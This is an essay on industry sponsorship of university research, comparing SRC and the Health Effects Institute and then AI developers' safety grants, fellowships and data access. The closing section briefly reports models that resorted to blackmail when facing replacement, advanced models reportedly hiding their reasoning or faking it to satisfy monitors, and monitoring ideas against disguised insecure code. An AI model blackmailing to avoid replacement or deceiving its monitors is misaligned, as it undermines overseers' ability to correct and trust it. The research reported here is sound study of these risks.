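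In 2011, SRC advised that all parties to a partnership keep a yearly right to end or redirect the work. That right would let SRC withdraw from a project that was going well if budgets had changed enough. The advice was not a clause in this scientist's contract. But where members renew projects annually, as they intended to do with those chosen in 2023, a three-year grant provides one year of funding, with two more expected but not guaranteed.

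Despite the loss, under SRC's standard terms the scientist could still publish his first-year findings, and his university would still own any inventions. He had arguably gained the power to choose a new question, since no contract now tied him to the old one, but he had lost the means to finish the research.

The invitation also meant he had to show that individual member companies wanted the project enough to put money into it. SRC's usual vote favours a project that many members find useful, even if none of them would pay for it separately.

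Even the commitments might not have saved his project. NIST gave SMART USA its award in January 2025, after a competition that began in May 2024, and expected a combined public and private investment of more than $1 billion. On 10 December 2025 the institute learned that it was losing the federal money. According to Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled* (2025), officials told it that the termination was "for convenience", a government contracting term for ending an agreement without alleging fault.

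SRC was now in much the same position as the scientist, because its sponsor's priorities had changed. That December, an update to NIST's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2024) confirmed that the Commerce Department had chosen to end the award and would keep building a portfolio of investments in critical technologies. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) called the decision "arbitrary and capricious", pointing out that more than 100 partners had joined the institute and warning that companies would hesitate to work with an agency that broke its commitments. They were criticising an administration of the other party, but the institute was not an isolated case. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that Commerce later cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had provided for chip research.

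These cancellations weaken the idea that a professor can escape a consortium's changing plans by relying on public money. They also show a danger in combining public and industry money, as SRC did at SMART USA. A professor with separate industry and federal grants could lose either one and keep a laboratory running, but if both sponsors pay through the same institute, one decision can stop all the money.

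### What other universities have signed

SRC's terms look better on some of the four powers than those of other agreements between universities and industry. In 1994, Cohen, Florida and Goe first reported results from the largest survey of such agreements, which covered US university-industry research centres with at least $100,000 a year in outside funding, some of it from a company. They found 1,056 of these centres at 203 universities, and 511 centres answered a detailed questionnaire covering 1990.

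Cohen and colleagues later reported that 65 percent of the centres said industry had a moderate to strong influence on the direction of their research. More than half said companies could force them to delay publication, and over a third said companies could have data deleted.

These figures show what companies were allowed to do, not how often they did it. The share that allowed deletion may also cover very different clauses. Removing a company's own secret recipe from a paper protects something it lent to the researchers, but removing an unwelcome measurement changes what readers learn from the paper. SRC's 2023 terms allow the first kind of removal, and a centre with a similar clause could reasonably have told the survey that it allowed deletion.

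Universities also generally accepted these terms willingly. More than three-quarters of the centres said that the main push to create them had come from professors and administrators. Eighty-six percent received government support, so companies often held these rights over research that taxpayers had helped to fund.

A university's bargaining power affected what it had to accept. Cohen and colleagues found that prestigious universities with strong federal funding could often avoid the harmful effects of industry money, while less prestigious research universities could not. MIT can warn its faculty about SRC's terms and let some of them seek funding elsewhere. A department that depends on SRC for its chip research may have to sign the same contract because it has fewer alternatives. SRC chose from the start to include universities that were not yet strong in the field, so its standard terms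 may leave some professors less free than others.

The researchers also interviewed managers at eight companies and found them generally disenchanted with large centres. With so many participants, the managers said, it was hard for any one company to influence the research or obtain the inventions. Most preferred a contract with a single professor, which gave them more control. Joint funding therefore seems to dilute each sponsor's power. But the professor doesn't necessarily gain the power that each company gives up, because the companies can still set the agenda together, as SRC's members do.

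Nearly all these managers also worried that ties to industry were drawing universities away from basic research. In *The Role of the University*, a later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Florida warned that universities must guard against agreements that limit or delay what researchers can disclose. He directed the warning at government policies as well as companies.

### Twelve Canadian agreements

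The survey relied on centres' descriptions of their own policies, whereas the Canadian Association of University Teachers read the actual agreements. It identified about 20 collaborations, but most of the universities refused to provide copies, so it filed requests under access-to-information laws and appealed refusals. Some of the documents it received were too heavily redacted to analyse. That left 12 agreements, seven for research and five for teaching programmes. Two of the research agreements were for consortia, one in heavy oil and the other in aerospace.

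Five of the 12 agreements guaranteed the right to publish, with a delay of up to 60 days allowed for patents. Another five did not, and two were unclear. Seven had no specific protection for academic freedom. Universities kept complete control of academic matters in only half of the 12. Only one of the seven research agreements used peer review to decide which projects to fund, and only two specifically guaranteed researchers access to all data from their own projects.

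Access to data hardly comes up in the debate about SRC, where students usually take the measurements in their own laboratories. It matters much more when the sponsor owns the equipment or collects the data, because a researcher may then be free to publish but lack the evidence to write a paper.

The association represents academic staff, and its strict principles would bar a funder from having any voice in the academic side of a collaboration. They also call for independent peer review of proposals. SRC would fail on both points because its members select the research, and so would almost any consortium that gives companies a say in return for their fees. These two principles are therefore a poor way to tell good consortia from bad ones, although the rules on publication and data are still useful. Twelve agreements are also too few to represent Canadian universities as a whole, particularly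 since the association could study only those it obtained in readable form.

Pfizer's $9 million agreement with the University of British Columbia and the province's cancer agency gave the company far more power than an SRC member has. Grens reports in *Industry Funds Limit Freedom* that Pfizer had a third of the seats on the research committee and could veto any decision alone. SRC's members aim for consensus, so a determined member might hold up a project, but it has no stated right to block one.

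A similar American review, Jennifer Washburn's *Big Oil Goes to College*, covered ten contracts between energy companies and universities, worth more than $800 million in total. As the Canadian Association of University Teachers summarises it, eight contracts gave the company full control over which proposals to fund, and none required independent peer review. Eight also did not specify how professors could apply and how the company would judge their proposals. SRC's members have much the same control over selection, but SRC publishes its deadlines and criteria. This doesn't let professors choose the question, but it helps them see what accepting the money will involve.

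### Whom the favourable study asked

The most favourable account of these arrangements is the 2014 case study in the journal *Minerva* that credits SRC with building a robust field of university research. It lists frequent contact between funders and researchers among SRC's strengths and suggests that federal programmes might copy some of SRC's methods. A charitable trust funded the study, so there is no reason to think that SRC paid for a favourable review.

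A bigger problem is whom the study interviewed. It lists 19 people: nine from SRC, eight from companies and two professors. SRC's staff and member companies know how they choose projects, what they hope to gain and whether the members are satisfied, so the study is good evidence on those subjects, and much of what it describes agrees with SRC's own documents. They are less well placed to judge whether a professor felt free to abandon a plan or publish a disappointing result.

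The two professors were at Harvard and MIT, the kind of universities that Cohen and colleagues found best able to resist a sponsor's restrictions. The list does not identify anyone whose proposal SRC had rejected or whose contract had ended early. Professors who never applied because their questions did not fit would be even harder to find, but they could best explain what the list of needs had excluded.

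A second favourable study covers SRC's search for a new switch. It relies on a single industry case, a limitation noted in its summary on Grantome. It also covers the part of SRC where professors had the most freedom to change direction, so its findings may not apply to someone with an ordinary three-year project.

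## When a sponsor's direction is worth its cost

If SRC shuts out some professors, its member companies also gain something by choosing the topics. Perhaps they could not have the gain without the exclusion. The argument for that view has three premises:

1. Research that a sponsor directs is easier for the sponsor to use.
2. Direction prevents some discoveries that nobody asked for.
3. Both effects come from the same control.

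If all three are true, a sponsor can get more usable research only by giving up some unexpected discoveries, and the remaining question is whether that trade is worth it.

The first premise is plausible for SRC, though easy to overstate. The imaginary Professor A plans three years of tests around a problem that several companies share. But A wanted to study contacts anyway, so some of the work's usefulness comes from selecting A rather than directing A. Unless another sponsor pays for the work, the second premise fits Professor B, whose question about superconducting crystals matched nothing on the list. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is the weakest.

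### Whether the same control does both

Member companies influence research at several points, and only some of that influence reduces researchers' freedom. If a company lends a researcher production wafers, the results become more useful to the company and the researcher gives up no freedom. This benefit doesn't depend on the company directing the research, since it could lend the same wafers to a federally funded professor who had never seen the industry's list of research needs.

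Members can also keep the list but loosen their control after the award, as they did in SRC's long-term university centres. If A finds that the edge of a crystal conducts surprisingly well, members can hold A to the six metals in the contract or let A study the edge. Letting A study the edge means they lose part of the comparison they paid for, but it may lead to a better contact.

The premise holds best for the choice of projects. SRC's 2023 call had money for about 36 projects, so funding one on an open question would have left one fewer for a listed need. Even here, much of the loss comes from the size of the budget, since a panel of professors with the same money would also have turned away most applicants, perhaps including A. The members' choice does the most damage when other sponsors make the same choice.

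The trade-off is over how much of the available money sponsors should reserve for topics they have chosen, and at what stage of research, which is a narrower question than the argument suggests.

### Why early research suits universities

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) presents a model that compares freedom with direction at each stage of research. The model assumes that a firm can own an idea at any stage, which removes the usual worry that competitors will copy a discovery. Universities still have an advantage in the model because scientists will accept lower pay to choose their own work.

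In the model, an idea must succeed at several consecutive stages to become a product worth V. At each stage, a scientist can pursue either a practical line of work, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that doesn't advance the product. A university pays a wage of wₐ and lets the scientist choose, and the scientist prefers the practical line with probability α. A firm requires the practical line and has to pay a higher wage, wₚ, to compensate for the lost freedom.

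At the last stage, the expected payoff is αpV − wₐ in a university and pV − wₚ in a firm. Direction therefore pays if:

(1 − α)pV > wₚ − wₐ

The left side is the value of the successes that a free scientist would have missed, and the right side is the extra pay.

Suppose the practical line of research succeeds half the time, a free scientist chooses it 80 percent of the time, and the pay premium for a directed scientist is 1. The free scientist succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the directed one with probability 0.5. Direction is worthwhile if the extra 0.1 chance of success is worth more than the premium, so the product's value, V, must exceed 10. In one illustration, Aghion and colleagues put academic pay at $100,000 a year and private pay at $200,000. The premium is then $100,000, and the product must be worth more than $1 million.

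Success at an early stage is worth much less than the product, because it only buys the chance to attempt the next stage. Suppose a product worth $10 million needs five successful stages, with the same odds and pay at each. Working backwards from the last stage gives these values:

| Stage | Value of succeeding at this stage | Expected payoff in a firm | Expected payoff in a university |
|---|---|---|---|
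| 5 (last) | $10 million | $4.8 million | $3.9 million |
| 4 | $4.8 million | $2.2 million | $1.82 million |
| 3 | $2.2 million | $900,000 | $780,000 |
| 2 | $900,000 | $250,000 | $260,000 |
| 1 | $260,000 | −$70,000 | $4,000 |

The first two stages belong in a university and the last three in a firm. No firm would start this project, because it would expect to lose money at the first stage.

The result depends heavily on the pay premium. The best evidence that Aghion and colleagues cite is a study by Scott Stern, who compared the job offers each new biology PhD had received. The gap was roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary, far less than the doubling in the example. With a premium of $25,000, the threshold falls to $250,000 and the firm does better at all five stages, so the university is no longer needed.

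Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job. Some scientists would not work for a company at any likely salary, so only a university can hire them. The simple model also leaves out the pay of the managers who direct the research. Both points are reasonable, but neither provides a better estimate.

Their stronger reply is that the alternative line is sometimes valuable. In a second version of the model, a scientist who leaves the practical line may have an idea that opens new lines of research that are too far from a product for a firm to start. If the chance is one in five and the idea would open ten lines worth $50,000 each, the expected gain from each departure is $100,000, which raises the threshold for direction from $1 million to $1.2 million. This puts a dollar figure on the second premise of the trade-off argument, although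 nobody can estimate that figure well in advance.

The evidence for this version is thin. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed companies, only one of which changed its core business between its first business plan and its third year on the stock market. They admit that this is hardly a sharp test. A company can keep the same business and still do varied research.

### Direction at university pay

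SRC fits neither side of the comparison because its members choose topics, as a firm would, but the professors and students stay on university pay. If they receive no premium, the right side of the condition is zero, and in the simple model direction is worthwhile however far the research is from a product.

Even when a sponsor's direction looks like a bargain, a researcher may be giving up freedom without compensation. A was glad to study contacts, so A lost no freedom. If B recasts the superconductivity question as a contact problem to win a contract, B loses some freedom, but SRC pays B no more than it pays A.

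Having to pay extra to direct scientists gives a firm a reason to leave early research alone. A consortium doesn't pay this premium. In the example with new lines of research, removing the premium cuts the threshold from $1.2 million to $200,000, even if the members count every lost line at its full value. They probably wouldn't, since a discovery in another field may be worth nothing to a chip maker. Aghion and colleagues did not apply their model to consortia, but it suggests that a consortium will direct more research than is good for everyone else.

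SRC directs researchers less closely than a manager would, though. Its direction was loosest in its longest-range programme, the search for a new switch, where freedom is most valuable according to the model.

### When the sponsor would rather not know

In the model, everyone gains when research succeeds. This is roughly true of chip research, but it may be false when companies such as vehicle makers or AI developers pay for research on the harm their own products might do.

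Suppose a study could show that something in vehicle exhaust causes asthma. The finding would be worth $10 million to the public but would cost a manufacturer $5 million in redesigned engines. The better the manufacturer is at directing research, the less likely the public is to get the finding.

US car rules provide a real example. Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency, appointed at least two science advisers who had received industry money for research that supported weaker greenhouse gas rules for cars, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. A carmakers' trade group used such research to cast doubt on the link between air pollution and diseases such as asthma. The scientists may have been sincere, like those in Holman and Bruner's model of drug research.

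### Keeping some money away from the sponsor's list

The simplest remedy is a mixed portfolio, in which the sponsor directs only part of the budget. SRC already runs programmes with different time horizons, but it could also reserve, say, six projects out of 36 for questions that aren't on any list. B could then apply. But if the members also voted on those six, they would probably favour the questions closest to their own interests.

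Promises of freedom are also hard for a sponsor to keep. Aghion and colleagues extended their model to firms such as 3M and Google, which let some employees spend a day a week on their own ideas. In this version, a manager must work to learn which line of research is practical before imposing it. The manager works harder at this when success is worth more, and doubling the value of success doubles the chance that the manager will step in. Members of a consortium might likewise leave a professor alone until the work began to look useful. In the model, university administrators can promise freedom more credibly because they don't profit from directing anyone.

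A university can still influence its scientists' choices with modest bonuses. Suppose that when scientists prefer the alternative line, half the time they would give it up for $100,000, and half the time they would need $900,000. A $100,000 bonus for taking the practical line, with a lower base salary to match, is enough to change their choice in the first case, but they remain free to pursue the alternative in the second. This raises the share of the time they take the practical line from 80 to 90 percent. Expected pay rises by only $10,000, and the value at which a firm does better than the university rises from $1 million to $1.8 million.

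The bonus gets half of the missing practical work done without overruling anyone with a strong preference, which is a further reason to doubt that the same control always produces both usefulness and lost discoveries. Aghion and colleagues concede that they made the best case for such incentives. A university usually cannot tie a bonus to the choice of a research line, and rewards such as citations are only loosely related to usefulness.

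Public co-funding is another possible remedy, but its effect depends on who reviews the proposals. The National Science Foundation's *IUCRC solicitation*, which covers university research centres supported by both companies and the government, lists research "to meet shared industrial needs" as its first objective. Centres with more company members can also get more federal money. This adds public support to companies' priorities instead of balancing them.

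Separate public review can even narrow the agenda if each sponsor has a veto. Suppose 100 professors apply, and the companies and a public panel each independently like 30 of the proposals. About nine projects qualify if both sponsors must agree, compared with about 51 if either can fund a project alone. There may not be money for all 51, but a professor whose idea doesn't interest the companies still has a chance.

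The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) used an arrangement that fell between these two in its search for a new switch. In 2011, according to SRC, it chose its small projects from research centres that NSF was already supporting, and SRC and NSF shared the cost. NSF had decided which centres to build, and the companies then had a say in which of the centres' questions got more money. If the companies lost interest, a centre could still continue its other work.

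### The Health Effects Institute

None of these arrangements deals with a sponsor that would rather not have an answer. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston tries to address this by having sponsors pay for research without choosing the studies. EPA and the motor vehicle industry chartered HEI in 1980 to do impartial research on urban air quality, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). EPA had to regulate vehicle emissions, and manufacturers had to pay to meet the rules, so each had reason to distrust research the other had paid for. In slides on its history, HEI traces the idea to 1978 and 1979, when EPA's head and company chief executives were looking for science they could trust.

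HEI typically gets balanced funding from EPA and the industry, according to Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*. The sponsors have a say at the start of the process and very little after that. Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) sets out most of the division of labour:

| Decision | Sponsors' part | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Board members | Must approve them | EPA's head and the core industry sponsors |
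| Members of the expert committees | None | The board |
| Research priorities | Suggest topics | The research committee |
| Calls for proposals | Comment on drafts | The research committee |
| Choice of studies | None | The board, on the research committee's advice |
| Review of results | None | A separate review committee |

The Health Effects Institute also bars its sponsors' employees from both committees.

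The research committee's role ends when the study does. Outside experts and the review committee, which had no part in choosing the study, then examine the final report, and the review committee writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. According to *HEI's Research and Review Processes*, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) publishes the report and commentary together, whether the findings are positive or negative. A sponsor that dislikes a result therefore has no formal way to block its publication. HEI also sends outside auditors to check some studies midway, including those that regulators are likely to use.

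The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has published findings that its industry sponsors had little reason to welcome. Its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports that lawmakers and industry groups questioned the studies of fine particles and death rates behind the 1997 air pollution standards. HEI commissioned a reanalysis of the data, which confirmed the original findings in 2000. A more recent HEI study found that national rules on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against traffic congestion appeared to have done little.

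These examples come from HEI's own list of achievements, but they show that its sponsors could not prevent unwelcome results. They are weaker evidence of which questions never reached a call for proposals.

HEI's research is also useful. EPA cited 38 HEI reports in its latest scientific assessments of four kinds of air pollution. The sponsors chose none of the studies, so research can be highly relevant even when sponsors don't control who does it. This is the clearest evidence against the third premise of the trade-off argument.

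HEI's researchers still work under direction. Its committees write calls for specific problems and look for studies that fit together, so someone with an unrelated question about air would do no better there than B did at SRC. HEI has moved the power to direct research from interested sponsors to independent experts. This helps when sponsors would dislike the answer, but much less when nobody thought to ask the question. HEI does offer new investigators three years of funding for original work, though their projects must also match its interests.

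Doubts about HEI go back to its first years. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) responded to questions from Congress about whether HEI had an adequate structure and controls, produced credible and relevant research, had reduced disputes over data, and was worth the money. Today, the main objections to its design concern the power sponsors keep.

Sponsors may influence HEI's agenda. HEI maintains that its committees set the final priorities, but the record of EPA's latest grant on HigherGov, a database of federal awards, describes the aim as meeting research needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors" in the five-year plan. Both can be true if the committees choose among topics that sponsors have raised, and the same record mentions consultation with others. Still, it would take a determined committee to put forward a topic that both EPA and the manufacturers preferred to avoid.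 The board appoints the committees, and sponsors must approve its members, which may make such determination less likely. But EPA and the industry both have to agree on board members, so neither can easily fill the board with allies.

The other objection is that sponsors can stop paying. HEI renews its funding every five years. EPA gave $25 million for 2015 to 2020 and, according to its *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*, the same for the next five years, but the grant that began in September 2025 is for $15 million. If manufacturers had been giving $5 million a year to match EPA and kept doing so, their share would rise from half to about 63 percent. If they cut their payments to match EPA's, HEI would get $6 million a year from EPA and manufacturers combined instead of $10 million. So HEI could follow all its rules and still become more dependent on industry or do less research.

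Vehicle makers benefit from giving up control on terms like these, because regulators would discount any favourable finding from scientists the companies had picked. Chip makers get no such benefit. They want contacts that work in their own factories, and a committee without their engineers might be worse at choosing projects for that purpose. Under HEI's rules, SRC's members would therefore lose more than vehicle makers do, and some might stop paying.

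## How AI developers support academic safety research

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Some of this research improves the products of AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models. Developers want such research for the same reason chip makers do. Other safety research could show that developers' products are dangerous, which is the situation the Health Effects Institute was set up to handle for vehicle makers.

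Some of this research helps developers build safer models. Anthropic reports that a researcher on its fellowship programme devised a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The method needed only a few examples of each attack, and the company used it in its own safeguards.

Other research assesses developers' models and the claims developers make about them. Anthropic names three outside bodies that have tested its models: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its US counterpart, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models.

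In a study funded by Anthropic, the company's fellows placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where models that faced replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail. The result is both an unflattering assessment of the models and evidence of a fault that developers can try to fix. However, Anthropic had agreed to the project in advance. Developers have more reason to want control over outside tests shortly before a launch, when a bad result could delay a product, than over research into new defences against jailbreaks.

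### Grants and joint funds

OpenAI opened a $10 million grant programme with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in December 2023. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applications were due by 18 February, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline (Aschenbrenner, 2023, *Superalignment Fast Grants*).

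Applicants proposed their own projects, but OpenAI named the directions it preferred. The first was weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a powerful model can learn to do a task well from a less capable supervisor. OpenAI was already working on this. Collin Burns, who contributed to the grant announcement, was the lead author of a 2023 study that trained GPT-4 on judgements from the much weaker GPT-2.

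The programme and the team behind it no longer exist, according to a New Yorker investigation described in The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). OpenAI has since made grants on other subjects. In August 2026 it funded think tanks and other organisations to study AI's economic and social effects (Chalfant, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, 2026).

OpenAI has also paid into the Alignment Project, a fund for technical research run by UK AISI. The institute launched it in July 2025 to support work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The fund began with about £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined later and brought the total to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the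 fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13, at an average of about £450,000 each.

UK AISI sets the Alignment Project's research priorities, and applicants say which one their project fits. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first round of judging: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether anyone could act on the results, and the strength of the team. For the fourth criterion, applicants should consider how their research fits "industry or regulatory needs". Each shortlisted applicant then spends about four weeks improving the proposal with an adviser before a panel that excludes those advisers assesses it. UK AISI normally pays monthly, after the work, and only if the researchers have reported on their milestones.

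The companies' part in choosing the winners is less clear. The guidance lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, so they could have done this, though the guidance doesn't specify how much their scores would count. OpenAI joined after the experts had reviewed the proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) did not influence the selection and only let the fund support more of the projects already vetted. At the average award, that sum would fund about 12 projects.

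The Alignment Project lies somewhere between the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), whose members choose the research, and the Health Effects Institute, whose sponsors have no part in choosing studies. Its first awards were broader than one company's product plans. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. OpenAI cited this breadth as a reason for contributing, saying that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap".

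Developers also support outside work through their joint AI Safety Fund. The fund chose one group of grantees from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

When UK AISI announced the Alignment Project's first awards, it said a second round would open in the summer. It later wrote on the fund's home page that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

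### Fellowships

Fellowships bring researchers into closer contact with a developer, at least for a few months, whereas grants usually leave them in their own laboratories. Anthropic planned its first fellowship programme for 10 to 15 people over six months, and said that such collaborations could speed up progress towards its safety priorities. The placements now last four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

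Anthropic's staff propose projects, and fellows choose among them and shape the work with their mentors. Fellows therefore have more say than a doctoral student who joins an SRC project after the professor has promised the tests. But a fellow whose question interests no mentor is in much the same position as the imaginary Professor B. Anthropic expects a public output, usually a paper.

In a job notice for its 2026 fellowship cohorts, Anthropic offered each fellow a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $65,000 and $60,000 over four months. The programme doesn't require a doctorate, and it takes people from physics and cybersecurity as well as computer science. But fellows work full-time, so the programme suits a student between degrees better than a professor with classes to teach.

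Anthropic reports that over 65 percent of the fellows have published work from their fellowship. The earlier job notice said that over 80 percent of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The two figures may be consistent, since a paper can be written before it is published and newer fellows have had less time to publish. More than 35 percent of past fellows went on to do safety work full-time at Anthropic. Unlike SRC's figure of two thirds, this figure excludes people who went to universities.

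OpenAI's equivalent, the Safety Fellowship, is still a pilot, scheduled to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Its priority areas include safety evaluation, privacy and the supervision of AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from the company, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. They do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they study its models from outside even though the company selects and mentors them.

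OpenAI's staff also mentor researchers through MATS, a separate fellowship programme. In *OpenAI Safety Team*, MATS tells applicants that most will work on projects that fit a mentor's ongoing research. Newcomers can learn a great deal that way, but the mentor's research largely determines their topic before they apply.

### Credits and data

Model access, or permission to study a developer's model, ranges from ordinary use through an interface to inspection of the model's internal workings. Computing credits, which pay for use through the interface, are the most modest form of support.

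OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year on any publicly available model. It lists areas of interest but welcomes other questions, and it reviews applications every three months. Anthropic gives free credits for safety and alignment work, and also excludes unreleased models. Both schemes let researchers choose their topics almost freely. The credits are small compared with fellowship funding, since an Anthropic fellow can spend 15 times OpenAI's maximum in a month.

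OpenAI's usage policies still apply to people with research credits, which can be awkward for safety researchers in particular. Someone testing whether a model will give dangerous advice may look much like someone who wants it. If OpenAI suspends the account, the researcher has to appeal to the company whose model they are studying.

Data on how people use AI is harder to get than credits. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, study about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the groups wrote their own research questions and may publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could review their work only for users' privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and details that would help people break its rules. The Stanford group found that in more than half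 of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

Anthropic's model, Claude, read each conversation and answered the researchers' questions about it. Software then grouped the answers, and the researchers saw only the groups and their sizes. They could practise on a public collection of chats with another chatbot, where they could compare Claude's answers with the originals. But people use that chatbot more casually, and some questions that had worked on the public chats produced misleading groups on the conversations the researchers couldn't see.

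Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives more of the terms. The company picked groups it already knew and trusted. It made the final decision on which data to share, and it removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups of open-ended answers in each study. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. The Oxford researchers could not check that decision against the conversations, though it may well have been right.

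The table sets these programmes side by side.

| Programme | Who picks the topic | Who picks the winners | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants (closed) | Applicants, guided by OpenAI's preferences | OpenAI | Safety of superhuman AI |
| Alignment Project (closed to applications) | Applicants, guided by UK AISI's priorities | Expert panel; funders may also score | Monthly payment tied to milestones |
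| Anthropic's fellowship | Mentors propose; fellows choose | Anthropic | Four months, full-time |
| OpenAI's Safety Fellowship (pilot) | Fellows and mentors, within priority areas | OpenAI | No internal access |
| OpenAI's research credits | Researchers | OpenAI | $1,000; public models only |
| Anthropic's research credits | Researchers, within AI safety | Anthropic | Public models only |
| Anthropic's data pilot | Researchers | Anthropic | No raw conversations |

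When a developer runs a programme alone, it always chooses the researchers, even if they then choose the research question. Through that choice, it can favour some kinds of research over others without listing topics.

### A list that advises and a list that decides

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists problems that members of the company's alignment team considered important. The company asked them to describe these problems, then sorted the answers into categories. The team called the result a "tasting menu". It was not a list of work that Anthropic was coordinating or supporting, and it included many problems that the company lacked the capacity to invest in.

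Anthropic's recommendations are almost the reverse of a research needs document like SRC's. Professors have little chance of an SRC contract if they ignore its list, but they can ignore Anthropic's recommendations without losing any support that was on offer.

The entries also differ in what they explain. SRC's item on contacts to 2D crystals gives a maximum resistivity without explaining why it matters. Anthropic's item on activation monitoring sets no target, but explains an idea in enough detail that a student could get a thesis topic from it without contacting the company. The idea is to train a simple detector on a model's internal activity to recognize, for instance, when the model is writing insecure code. A model might disguise its code from a human reader or a weaker AI, but its internal activity would be harder for it to control. The entry also gives the main doubt, which is that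 a detector trained on artificial examples may miss real cases.

Unlike SRC's members, Anthropic's researchers also didn't have to agree on common needs. Each could add a favourite problem. One suggestion was to use anomaly detection to compare a strong model with a weak one, a problem they believed nobody had yet explored.

But advice is now harder to separate from decisions about whom to support. Anthropic's fellowship page now refers readers to the recommendations for more detail on the research areas that interest the company, so for applicants the list has become a guide to what the people choosing the fellows would like to see. Some philanthropic funders go further and attach similar lists to their calls for proposals.

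Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also has a public research agenda for alignment, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field. Professors who want their work to be useful to developers can therefore read several developers' agendas, but no consortium combines them into one list.

### Whose money it is

AI developers provide a minority of the money in some safety research funds and all of it in others. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also back the project, so the companies' combined share must be higher, but UK AISI's announcement gives an amount only for OpenAI. Agencies of the British, Canadian and Australian governments are among the project's public backers.

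Anthropic's fellowship may have cost about 70 percent as much as the whole Alignment Project fund. If 200 fellows each received about $125,000 in stipend and computing, the total would be $25 million, compared with about $36 million for the Alignment Project at the exchange rate OpenAI used. That total is also nearly twice what SRC offered universities in its 2024 calls. The estimate is rough because the first fellows stayed longer and may have been paid at different rates. It also leaves out the mentors' time, which might be worth more to a fellow than the computing.

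Philanthropic and developer funding sometimes overlap. Eric Schmidt helped pay for OpenAI's grants in 2023, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy he co-founded, is one of the Alignment Project's backers. The two programmes therefore share a donor in part, although different people select the recipients.

Grant totals also omit the research funders do themselves. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in its own alignment research. But the funding open to outside applicants matters more to a professor choosing a topic, and the public part of that funding has shrunk for now because the Alignment Project is closed.

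### Why access can steer more than cash

A professor who loses one grant can apply for another, but only the company that owns an unreleased model can give permission to study it. For example, a professor might want to know whether a developer's strongest unreleased model hides its reasoning from the people who monitor it. A £1 million grant would pay for students, computers and years of credits on public models, but it would not provide access to the unreleased one. If the company refuses access, the professor has to choose a different question or a different model.

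This matters more as the gap between public and internal models grows. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. According to the article, an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

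According to the same sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a false account of it to satisfy a human monitor. Anyone limited to public models may be unable to study that behaviour in its strongest form. OpenAI partly agrees. When it explained its gift to the Alignment Project, it said that developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing. On that view, outsiders should concentrate on other work, which OpenAI's gift helps fund.

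Developers sometimes open a restricted model to outsiders, but research may not be the reason. Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for the general public because of its ability to find security flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about 200 organisations could use it, in fields such as power, healthcare and communications. Anthropic declined to name the newly added organisations. Granting access this way is sensible for organisations that need to repair their software, but it isn't designed to find the researchers with the best questions about the model.

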